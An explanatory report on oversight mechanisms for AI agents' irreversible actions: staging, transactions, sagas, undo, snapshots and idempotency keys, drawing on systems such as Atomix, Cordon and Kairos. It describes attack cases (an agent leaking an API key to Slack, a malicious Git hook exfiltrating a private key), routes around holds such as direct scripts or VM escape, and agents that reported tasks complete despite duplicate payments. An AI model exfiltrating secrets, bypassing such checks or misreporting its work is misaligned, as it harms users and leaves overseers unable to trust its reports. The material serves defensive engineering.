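Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own study is weak evidence against this, because the testers were clicking through a long series of mostly routine prompts. An engineer who sees a few irreversible calls a day, with their effects explained, has a much easier task, and the study did not measure how well people do it.

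## Can holding back an action's effects create time to check?

A gate has to allow or block an agent's call immediately unless the software can accept the call and delay its effect, which engineers call staging. For example, when an agent asks to send an email, the software puts the message in an outbox and releases it later. The check then happens between the agent's request and the commit.

Staging an action, which means holding back its effects, gives an agent a recovery margin like a vehicle's. Sending an email immediately can lead to a state that can't be recovered from. Putting it in an outbox first keeps the situation recoverable, because somebody can still delete it as a fallback until it is sent.

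The margin also depends on what ends the hold. Gmail's undo feature holds a message for at most 30 seconds, then sends it whether or not anyone has checked it. If a message instead stays in the outbox until it passes a check, a slow check delays the message but doesn't let it go out unchecked.

### Real actions and output commit

Databases have worked this way for decades. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or none do, and sorts the actions into three kinds. If a transaction fails, the system doesn't need to undo unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo protected actions, such as changing a database record. Nobody can undo real actions, such as dispensing cash. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as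 further examples of real actions.

Gray's rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits. Suppose a customer asks a cash machine for $100. The bank's computer reduces the account balance, a change it can reverse, and writes a note to dispense the money. If the computer fails before the commit, it restores the balance, and no cash has left the machine. After the commit, it carries out the note. Each note has a number, so if the computer crashes and rereads its notes, it can skip the ones it has already carried out.

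Programs that run for a long time on many computers have a related difficulty, called the output commit problem. They save their state at intervals so that they can restart from it after a crash. But a printer can't undo what it has printed, as Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002). Before sending any output, the system must therefore make sure that it could recover the state that produced that output. This takes time, and Elnozahy and colleagues use the delay between issuing an output and releasing it as one measure of performance.

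Neither method checks whether the output is right. A cash machine that follows Gray's rule still pays a thief who has the right card and PIN. Staging for AI agents uses the same delay but also checks what the agent is about to do.

### A four-hour window for email

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) used a delay to give people time to repair a mistake. They built an email store whose operators could rewind the whole server to an earlier state, fix it, and replay the users' messages and commands. This would help an operator who had accidentally configured the server to reject mail for valid addresses.

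A sender who has received a final rejection may have phoned the recipient instead, and rewinding the server can't undo that, so the store doesn't deliver the message during the replay. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final rejection notice, typically by four hours. The sender immediately received a provisional notice saying that delivery had failed but the server would keep trying. If the operator repaired the server and replayed the delivery within that time, the message arrived and the server never sent the final rejection.

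This works because mail servers normally report back to the sender only when delivery fails, so nobody is waiting for an answer. But if the server refuses the name of a new mail folder, the user finds out at once and probably picks another, so the store doesn't retry the failed request during a replay. Similarly, an agent can continue without the results of some calls but needs the results of others to choose its next step.

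### A travel booking in Atomix

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to tool calls. In their example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix runs between the agent and its tools and treats the four calls as one transaction.

Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee. The agent receives the providers' real confirmations. The email can't be unsent, so Atomix holds it and returns an acknowledgement that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email before the customer sees it.

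Once all the calls have returned, the program that runs the agent seals the transaction, and Atomix rejects any later additions. Atomix then waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive. A company can also install its own check at this point. If everything passes, Atomix releases the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the hold on 500 transactions that ended in cancellation, for reasons such as a failed tool, a timeout or outdated information. Atomix released none of the 500 emails, while all 500 went out without any protection. In another 500 transactions that should have gone ahead, Atomix released every email.

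This test counted an email as invalid if its transaction was cancelled, regardless of the email's content. Atomix doesn't check content itself. In a separate test, it committed all 22 transactions with incorrect content, but none after Mohammadi and colleagues added a check for the error. Staging therefore creates time for a check, but a company still has to supply one.

Another test measured how well agents recovered from faults in customer service tasks for a retailer. Each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, such as losing the reply after the action had taken effect. With Atomix, the agent completed 57 percent of the tasks without duplicate actions or unrepaired leftovers. With checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats its calls, it completed 53 percent by the same standard. The agent attempted 30 tasks with each method, so the difference was one task.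 Six other methods reached at most 7 percent.

Atomix and checkpoint replay differed much more in the email test. Checkpoint replay sent 200 of the 500 invalid emails because it repeated calls that had already sent something, while Atomix sent none. Two other methods that held the email back also sent none, although they needed more code for each tool. The protection therefore seems to come from holding the email back.

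### A secret on its way to Slack

A hold is more useful if the check covers the whole task. Chen and colleagues designed Cordon for this purpose. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain an API key, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the on-call team.

Each call looks reasonable by itself, because the agent needs the logs to find the fault and the team expects a message. A gate that checks only the Slack call would process only a summary addressed to a normal channel. A filter could search the message for the key, but might miss it if the agent had encoded it. The danger is clear only when the gate checks the calls together, because the text going to Slack comes from a file that contained a secret.

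While the agent works, Cordon records this path from the log to the summary to the Slack message. One of its rules forbids any path from secret data to an outside destination that isn't authorised to receive it. Cordon applies the rule while the message is still in an outbox, before anyone has read it.

Cordon puts file changes into shadow state, a temporary version of the files that the agent can read and edit as if it were the real one. If the whole task passes the check, Cordon copies the changes into the real files and releases the held messages. Otherwise it discards both.

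The rule about secrets can block harmless messages, because a summary that leaves out the key follows the same path as one that includes it. Cordon can hold such a message until a person approves it, which turns some false blocks into delays. The rule also depends on Cordon detecting that the log contains a secret.

Shadow state can also reveal what a command does. In one test, an agent ran a routine-looking helper command that added data to an SSH configuration file, which holds remote login settings. The request didn't mention that file, but the change appeared in the shadow state, and Cordon blocked it.

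Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows, all of which ended in a harmful effect when the agent ran without protection. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit. Adapters that imitated nine kinds of existing defence stopped 14, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the commit.

This comparison favours Cordon, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk it tracks. Each existing defence faced only five of the 45 cases, so the result doesn't show how many a company would catch by combining several defences. A system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45, but Cordon still let the agent do ordinary work. With Cordon, the agent completed 90 percent of the tasks on one harmless benchmark, compared with 87.5 percent without it, and 100 percent on another in both cases.

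Approval adds some delay. When Cordon's test policy approved every held action, the average workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. A person who had to read the log before approving would probably take much longer.

### Waiting for more evidence

Some actions become easier to judge after the agent has taken a few more steps. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a code project. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a small script that Git runs whenever somebody saves a version of the project. Legitimate guides include this step too, so a gate that had to decide immediately would either block legitimate work or let in a malicious script.

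Their system, Kairos, puts the hook in a staged copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. Kairos blocks this request. A judge, which can be a language model or a person, then has good evidence for discarding the hook, so it never reaches the real project.

Kairos first applies fixed rules about which sources and destinations to trust, and sends only the unclear effects to the judge. Hempel and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, an older model that is easy to hijack. The share of successful attacks fell from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of harmless tasks, about as many as without protection.

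They also tried a stricter version that refused everything the rules couldn't clear. Attacks succeeded about as often as with the full system, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of harmless tasks. Holding unclear effects for a judge therefore doubled the completion rate without measurably weakening security.

The experiment can't show how much of this gain came from waiting. The stricter version removed both the hold and the judge, and a judge that decided each case immediately might have recovered many of the same tasks. To test the value of the delay, the same judge would need to review the same effects twice, once when they are requested and once just before they are committed.

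### When the agent needs a real reply

As with edit automata, holding an action back fails when the next step depends on the real result. Kairos therefore handles requests differently depending on whether the agent needs the answer. It can hold a request that would only return a confirmation and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the content of a web page, the judge has to decide before the request goes out, so staging creates no extra time for such calls.

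Stand-in replies also work less well as a task continues. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent under attack completed 37.1 percent of tasks with Kairos and 55.5 percent without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90 percent of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62 percent of it. Hempel and colleagues attribute the loss to later steps that depended on the held effects.

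If the judge refuses an effect, the agent's transcript may still contain the stand-in reply. The agent might then wrongly tell the user that an email has gone out, or plan a meeting around it. Kairos therefore reports refused effects to the agent. The wording of the stand-in reply probably matters too, since "queued" is accurate while the message waits and "sent" is not.

### Held actions can go out of date

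The longer a hold lasts, the more likely it is that something changes and a check made at the start no longer applies. Suppose an agent plans to change a record that other people update at random, once an hour on average. The chance that someone updates the record during the hold is about 0.3 percent for a 10-second hold and about 98 percent for a four-hour hold.

Atomix gives each record a version number, which goes up whenever a transaction changes the record. If the number has changed since the agent read the record, Atomix cancels the transaction and tries again with the new information. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents working on the same retail orders, some trying to cancel an order and others to change its address. The agents made about five conflicting changes per run without coordination, and none in 100 runs with Atomix.

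A change to data doesn't always make a planned action unsafe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, describe an agent that plans to promote a snapshot of some data, which means making it the version that others use. An audit note and a failed quality test can both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed test makes promotion unsafe. A check of the version number alone would stop promotion in both cases, while a check of whether the snapshot is still fit to promote would stop it only after the failed test.

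### Urgent actions and suspicious payments

In Chen and colleagues' outage example, the Slack message is urgent. If a reviewer takes 20 minutes to approve it, the on-call team may start work 20 minutes late. Software can sometimes release a harmless part immediately, as with Brown and Patterson's provisional notice. An agent could send a fixed outage message and hold back the summary drawn from the logs.

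Banks have a similar conflict between speed and checking, because customers expect transfers to arrive within seconds. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The victim approves the payment, so the approval is little evidence that it is safe. Before sending a payment, many UK banks run a check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account.

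Since 30 October 2024, UK law has also let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. The bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It must also need the extra time to question the customer or a relevant third party. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, says the maximum delay is four business days. If a customer orders a payment on a Monday, the bank must have its grounds by the end of Tuesday and can hold the payment until Friday.

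The delay must be no longer than necessary. The bank may use it only to decide whether to make the payment, as Financial Institutions News explains in *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). The regulations also cover how to tell the payer about the delay.

A selective hold like this keeps most payments fast, but it doesn't stop a fraud that raises no suspicion in time. An operator who holds only an agent's suspicious calls can likewise miss harmful ones, so it is safer to hold every call that can wait and could do great harm.

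### Wrong labels and ways around the hold

Staging protects only the effects that the software classifies as needing it. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix enforced that class and 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out.

Even a correctly labelled action can have side effects that cancelling it doesn't undo. Atomix runs reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but the hotel learns of the booking before the transaction commits. If the hotel then turns away another guest, cancelling the reservation doesn't bring that guest back.

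Atomix also controls only the calls that pass through its adapters, so a script that contacts a mail server directly would bypass the outbox. Cordon reduces this risk by running commands in a sandbox without network access unless the tool's declaration requires it. It also blocks tools whose effects it can't interpret, or records them as outside its protection.

Kairos puts the hold farther out, at the boundary of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) in which the whole agent runs. It intercepts the traffic between that machine and the outside. A tool call and a script that send the same data both produce a network request, so Kairos can hold either one. But a network request gives it less information about what the action means. A tool call might include the instruction "pay this supplier's invoice", while the network request contains only an address and some data.

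The design also assumes that the agent can't break out of the virtual machine. The AgentDojo test didn't cover this, because its tools were simulated and Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them through an adapter. The low rate of successful attacks is therefore evidence about the rules and the judge, but doesn't show how well the virtual machine would contain an agent that tried to escape.

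### Effects that cannot leave together

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier and email the delivery instructions, and neither is useful without the other. Staging can hold both until a check passes, but the software must then release them one at a time. If the payment goes through and the mail server fails, the task is half finished. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit, and found no way to rule it out from outside the services involved.

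Databases use two-phase commit to avoid partial commits. A coordinator checks whether every participant is ready to commit. Each participant that confirms gives up its right to back out alone, and the coordinator announces the commit only if all of them confirm. Gray compares this to a wedding, where the minister asks both partners before pronouncing them married. Ordinary mail servers and many web services have no way to provide this guarantee.

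*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that has the same boundary. Its database can save several internal changes, including changes to permissions and records of planned effects, as a single step. File changes, commands and calls to outside services can't be part of that step, so the system tracks their progress separately.

Releasing the effects in a careful order can reduce the damage. In the supplier example, the agent's software could release the email first if a late payment would be easier to fix than a payment without instructions. Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which didn't, so an operator knows what needs repair.

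## Can the effects of an action be reversed afterwards?

When a released effect turns out to be wrong, an agent's software can try compensation, a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as refunding a charge or canceling a booking. Compensation is the closest software counterpart of a vehicle's fallback, because the agent can act first and rely on a prepared procedure to correct a mistake later. It also has a recovery margin. If a hotel accepts free cancellations until Friday at 6 pm, the margin for a wrong booking is the time left until then.

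### Sagas

The method comes from databases, where long transactions held up shorter ones that needed the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a sequence of short transactions that each commit separately. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating steps amend the partial result.

Suppose a saga has steps T₁ to T₅, with compensating steps C₁ to C₄ for the first four. If T₅ fails, the system runs C₄, then C₃, C₂ and C₁. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If one step opened an account and the next paid money into it, the system has to take the money out before closing the account.

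However, each step takes effect before the saga has finished, so other people can act on it in the meantime. As with the withdrawn offer to a supplier, compensation can't reverse what they did.

### A trip with cancellation fees

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to language models. In their example, the software books a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. The compensating step for each booking is to cancel it on the provider's terms.

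Suppose the flight home is sold out. Cancelling the Cologne hotel costs $90, the train $20, the Berlin hotel nothing and the first flight $200. The traveller again has no bookings, but has lost $310 and has $4,690 left for the next attempt. A second failure at the same point would cost another $310.

Booking in a better order can reduce this loss. If the flight home is sold out one time in ten and nothing else ever fails, the original order loses an average of $31 per trip. Booking that flight first loses nothing, because there is nothing to cancel if it is sold out.

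SagaLLM keeps its records outside the language model, including confirmation numbers, cancellation terms and a graph of which bookings depend on which. After a failure, it uses the graph to work out what to cancel. Language models can lose track of what has already happened. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, an accident at 1:00 pm tripled travel times to and from an airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leaving for the airport at 1:05, although the original schedule had the driver arriving there at 12:40. A model that made the same mistake with bookings might fail to cancel one.

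The tests used four planning puzzles with no real bookings, and Chang and Geng give no success rates. The tests support keeping a log outside the model, but don't show how often compensation works.

### Undo and retry in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, test undo with agents that repair cloud systems, the servers and programs behind online services. An agent attempts a repair of at most 20 commands. STRATUS then compares the severity of the fault before and after, using the formula

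severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L.

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the severity has stayed the same or fallen, STRATUS keeps the repair. If it has risen, or the system has crashed, STRATUS undoes the commands one by one, starting with the latest.

The safety argument resembles the one for Simplex. Any repair that raises the severity is undone, so the severity cannot end up higher than it was before the repair. This assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. If an engineer changed the same settings during a repair, undo could erase the engineer's work, as restoring a saved file did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

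To make exact undo possible, STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo and makes some others reversible, for example by replacing a file deletion with a move to backup storage. It therefore still checks commands before running them, but only for whether they can be undone.

Using GPT-4o, an older model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 simulated cloud failures when it could undo a failed attempt and retry. It solved 2 when it had a single attempt, and 3 when it could retry but had to continue from the state the failed attempt left. Undo therefore made the agent much more capable as well as safer. On a second benchmark, it solved half of 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on restarting components, which cleared the simulated faults. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

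The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one example, a bad software update raises the severity from 15 to 30 before undo brings it back to 15. Customers would have worse service until then, and undo couldn't recall any emails the system had sent them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems.

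### What a snapshot restores

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of a program's state. Many agent frameworks can return an agent to an earlier point in its transcript, and some also restore its files. They can't restore anything held by an outside service.

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its own account, also studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough to recover. In 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made it again. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state, which restoring the agent's state doesn't fix.

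Choosing a snapshot is also difficult. In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, the median error occurred 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. A snapshot taken shortly before the failure would usually contain the error already, and restoring one taken before the error would discard most of the work.

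The AI model Claude did the annotation. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in those 88 runs, and Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake in 59 percent of them. This is only a rough check, because an error can originate at a different step from the decisive mistake. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well people following the same instructions would agree with Claude, and they did not test its judgements by rerunning the agents from a restored state. The tasks were question-answering and programming benchmarks, and none of the runs changed a third party's system. Restoring the agent's state would probably suffice less often in work that does change such systems.

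### Payments repeated after a restore

Restoring a snapshot can itself cause harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The framework restores the agent to a point before the payment. The agent's transcript no longer mentions the payment, so the agent makes it again. The bank would recognise an exact repeat by its reference number, but the agent generates a new number, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

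In the experiment, all ten restored runs made a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once.

Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval that it has already used. If a manager approves one deletion, the restored agent may still hold that approval and use it for a second deletion. The service can prevent this by keeping its own list of used approvals.

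Zheng and colleagues propose logging irreversible effects outside the agent and checking each new call against the log after a restore. If the agent tries to repeat Bob's payment, the software returns the original confirmation without paying again. If the recipient is different, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. A language model compares the calls, because a repeated call may differ in its details. The model could mistake a legitimate second payment for a repeat. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built the system, so they had not measured such errors.

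### When nobody knows whether the action happened

When a call times out, the service may never have received it, may have completed it and lost the reply, or may still be working on it. If the agent repeats a payment that went through, the customer pays twice. If it refunds a payment that never happened, the company may lose money.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this problem in 25,930 simulated runs. If the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, an agent could usually find out by looking it up. Leading models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of these runs. If the request was still in progress, the lookup found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs.

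Li proves that better checking can't solve this if the service has no way to recognise repeats. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes when a request has been lost. To do so, it must resend the request within that time. Now suppose the original request was only slow and takes effect after an hour. Everything the agent could observe in the first ten minutes is the same, so it resends the request and the action happens twice. Waiting longer works reliably only if the service has a known maximum delay.

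The better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise copies of a request and carry it out only once. When every service accepted such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it on a retry. *RetryBench* (2026) cites Li's finding that none of 432 repeated requests with the original key caused a duplicate. It is therefore safer for the software around the model to create the key and store it where a restore can't erase it.

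Keys work only if the service recognises them. In the main experiment in *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), small models completed 83.5 percent of tasks under normal conditions. After a lost reply, they succeeded in only 46.7 percent of the trials they could otherwise complete. Attaching keys prevented every duplicate in the three tasks whose services checked them, but every trial produced a duplicate in five tasks without such protection.

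If a service doesn't support keys, the software can still rule out risky actions. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that allows an action only if it would be safe in every state that fits the evidence. Al-Eryani's cautious monitor treats uncertain sensor readings the same way. Under Zhu and Chen's rule, two language models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks with a planner's advice and 9 without it. The planner had a list of every possible delay and outcome, which a company would rarely have for a real service.

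Agents often don't notice that they have anything to repair. In 90 percent of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

### How compensation differs from a vehicle's fallback

A car's brakes are part of the car, but compensating for an AI agent's action often depends on someone else. If the agent cancels a flight, the airline has to accept the cancellation, and the agent needs permission to request it. Zhu and colleagues point out that compensation, like any other action, can fail or have an unclear outcome. A refund, for example, can time out just as a payment can.

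The chance of at least one such failure rises with the number of steps a saga has to undo. If each of the four cancellations in the travel example has an independent 99 percent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent, so about one failed trip in 25 would leave at least one booking in place. Software can retry a failed cancellation, but only if a second request can't do further harm.

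A vehicle's fallback also has to pass verification before anyone relies on it, but engineers seldom verify compensation in advance. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as one of five kinds of failure, but it was not among the three they tested. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability". *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, found that evidence for practices such as rollback in agents came mainly from code repositories and test systems.

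One exception is *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which gives a machine-checked specification of how agents should save and resume their work, and tests five frameworks against it. Such a specification can't ensure that an airline will grant a refund, but a company can at least rehearse its own compensating steps in test accounts, including cutting the connection halfway through, and check which effects remain.

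### When recovery can replace a gate

Recovery can replace a gate if the company notices errors in time, the compensation works reliably and the remaining harm is acceptable. Let w be the time during which compensation is possible, d the longest time it takes to notice an error, and r the time the compensation takes. The first condition is

d + r < w.

If a hotel allows free cancellation for 24 hours and the company reviews its bookings once a day, an error made just after one review may be found too late to cancel for free. Reviewing every 12 hours would leave enough time.

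The costs matter too. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, K the cost of compensating for it, q the chance that compensation fails, and L the further loss if it does. Without a gate, the average cost per action is

p × (K + qL).

Suppose 1 percent of hotel bookings are wrong, cancelling one costs $20, and 2 percent of cancellations fail and lose $500. Errors then cost an average of 30 cents per booking, so a $1 review of each booking isn't worth it. Now suppose 1 percent of $50,000 bank transfers go to the wrong account, trying to recover one costs $100, and 60 percent of attempts fail. Errors then cost an average of $301 per transfer, so a $20 check of each transfer is worthwhile even if it catches only half of the errors.

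An average is a poor guide if the company couldn't survive a single loss, or if the loss falls on someone who never agreed to the risk. If an agent sends a patient's medical record to a stranger, the clinic can warn the patient and ask the stranger to delete it, which may limit the damage. But it can't undo the disclosure, so the check has to come before the agent sends the record.
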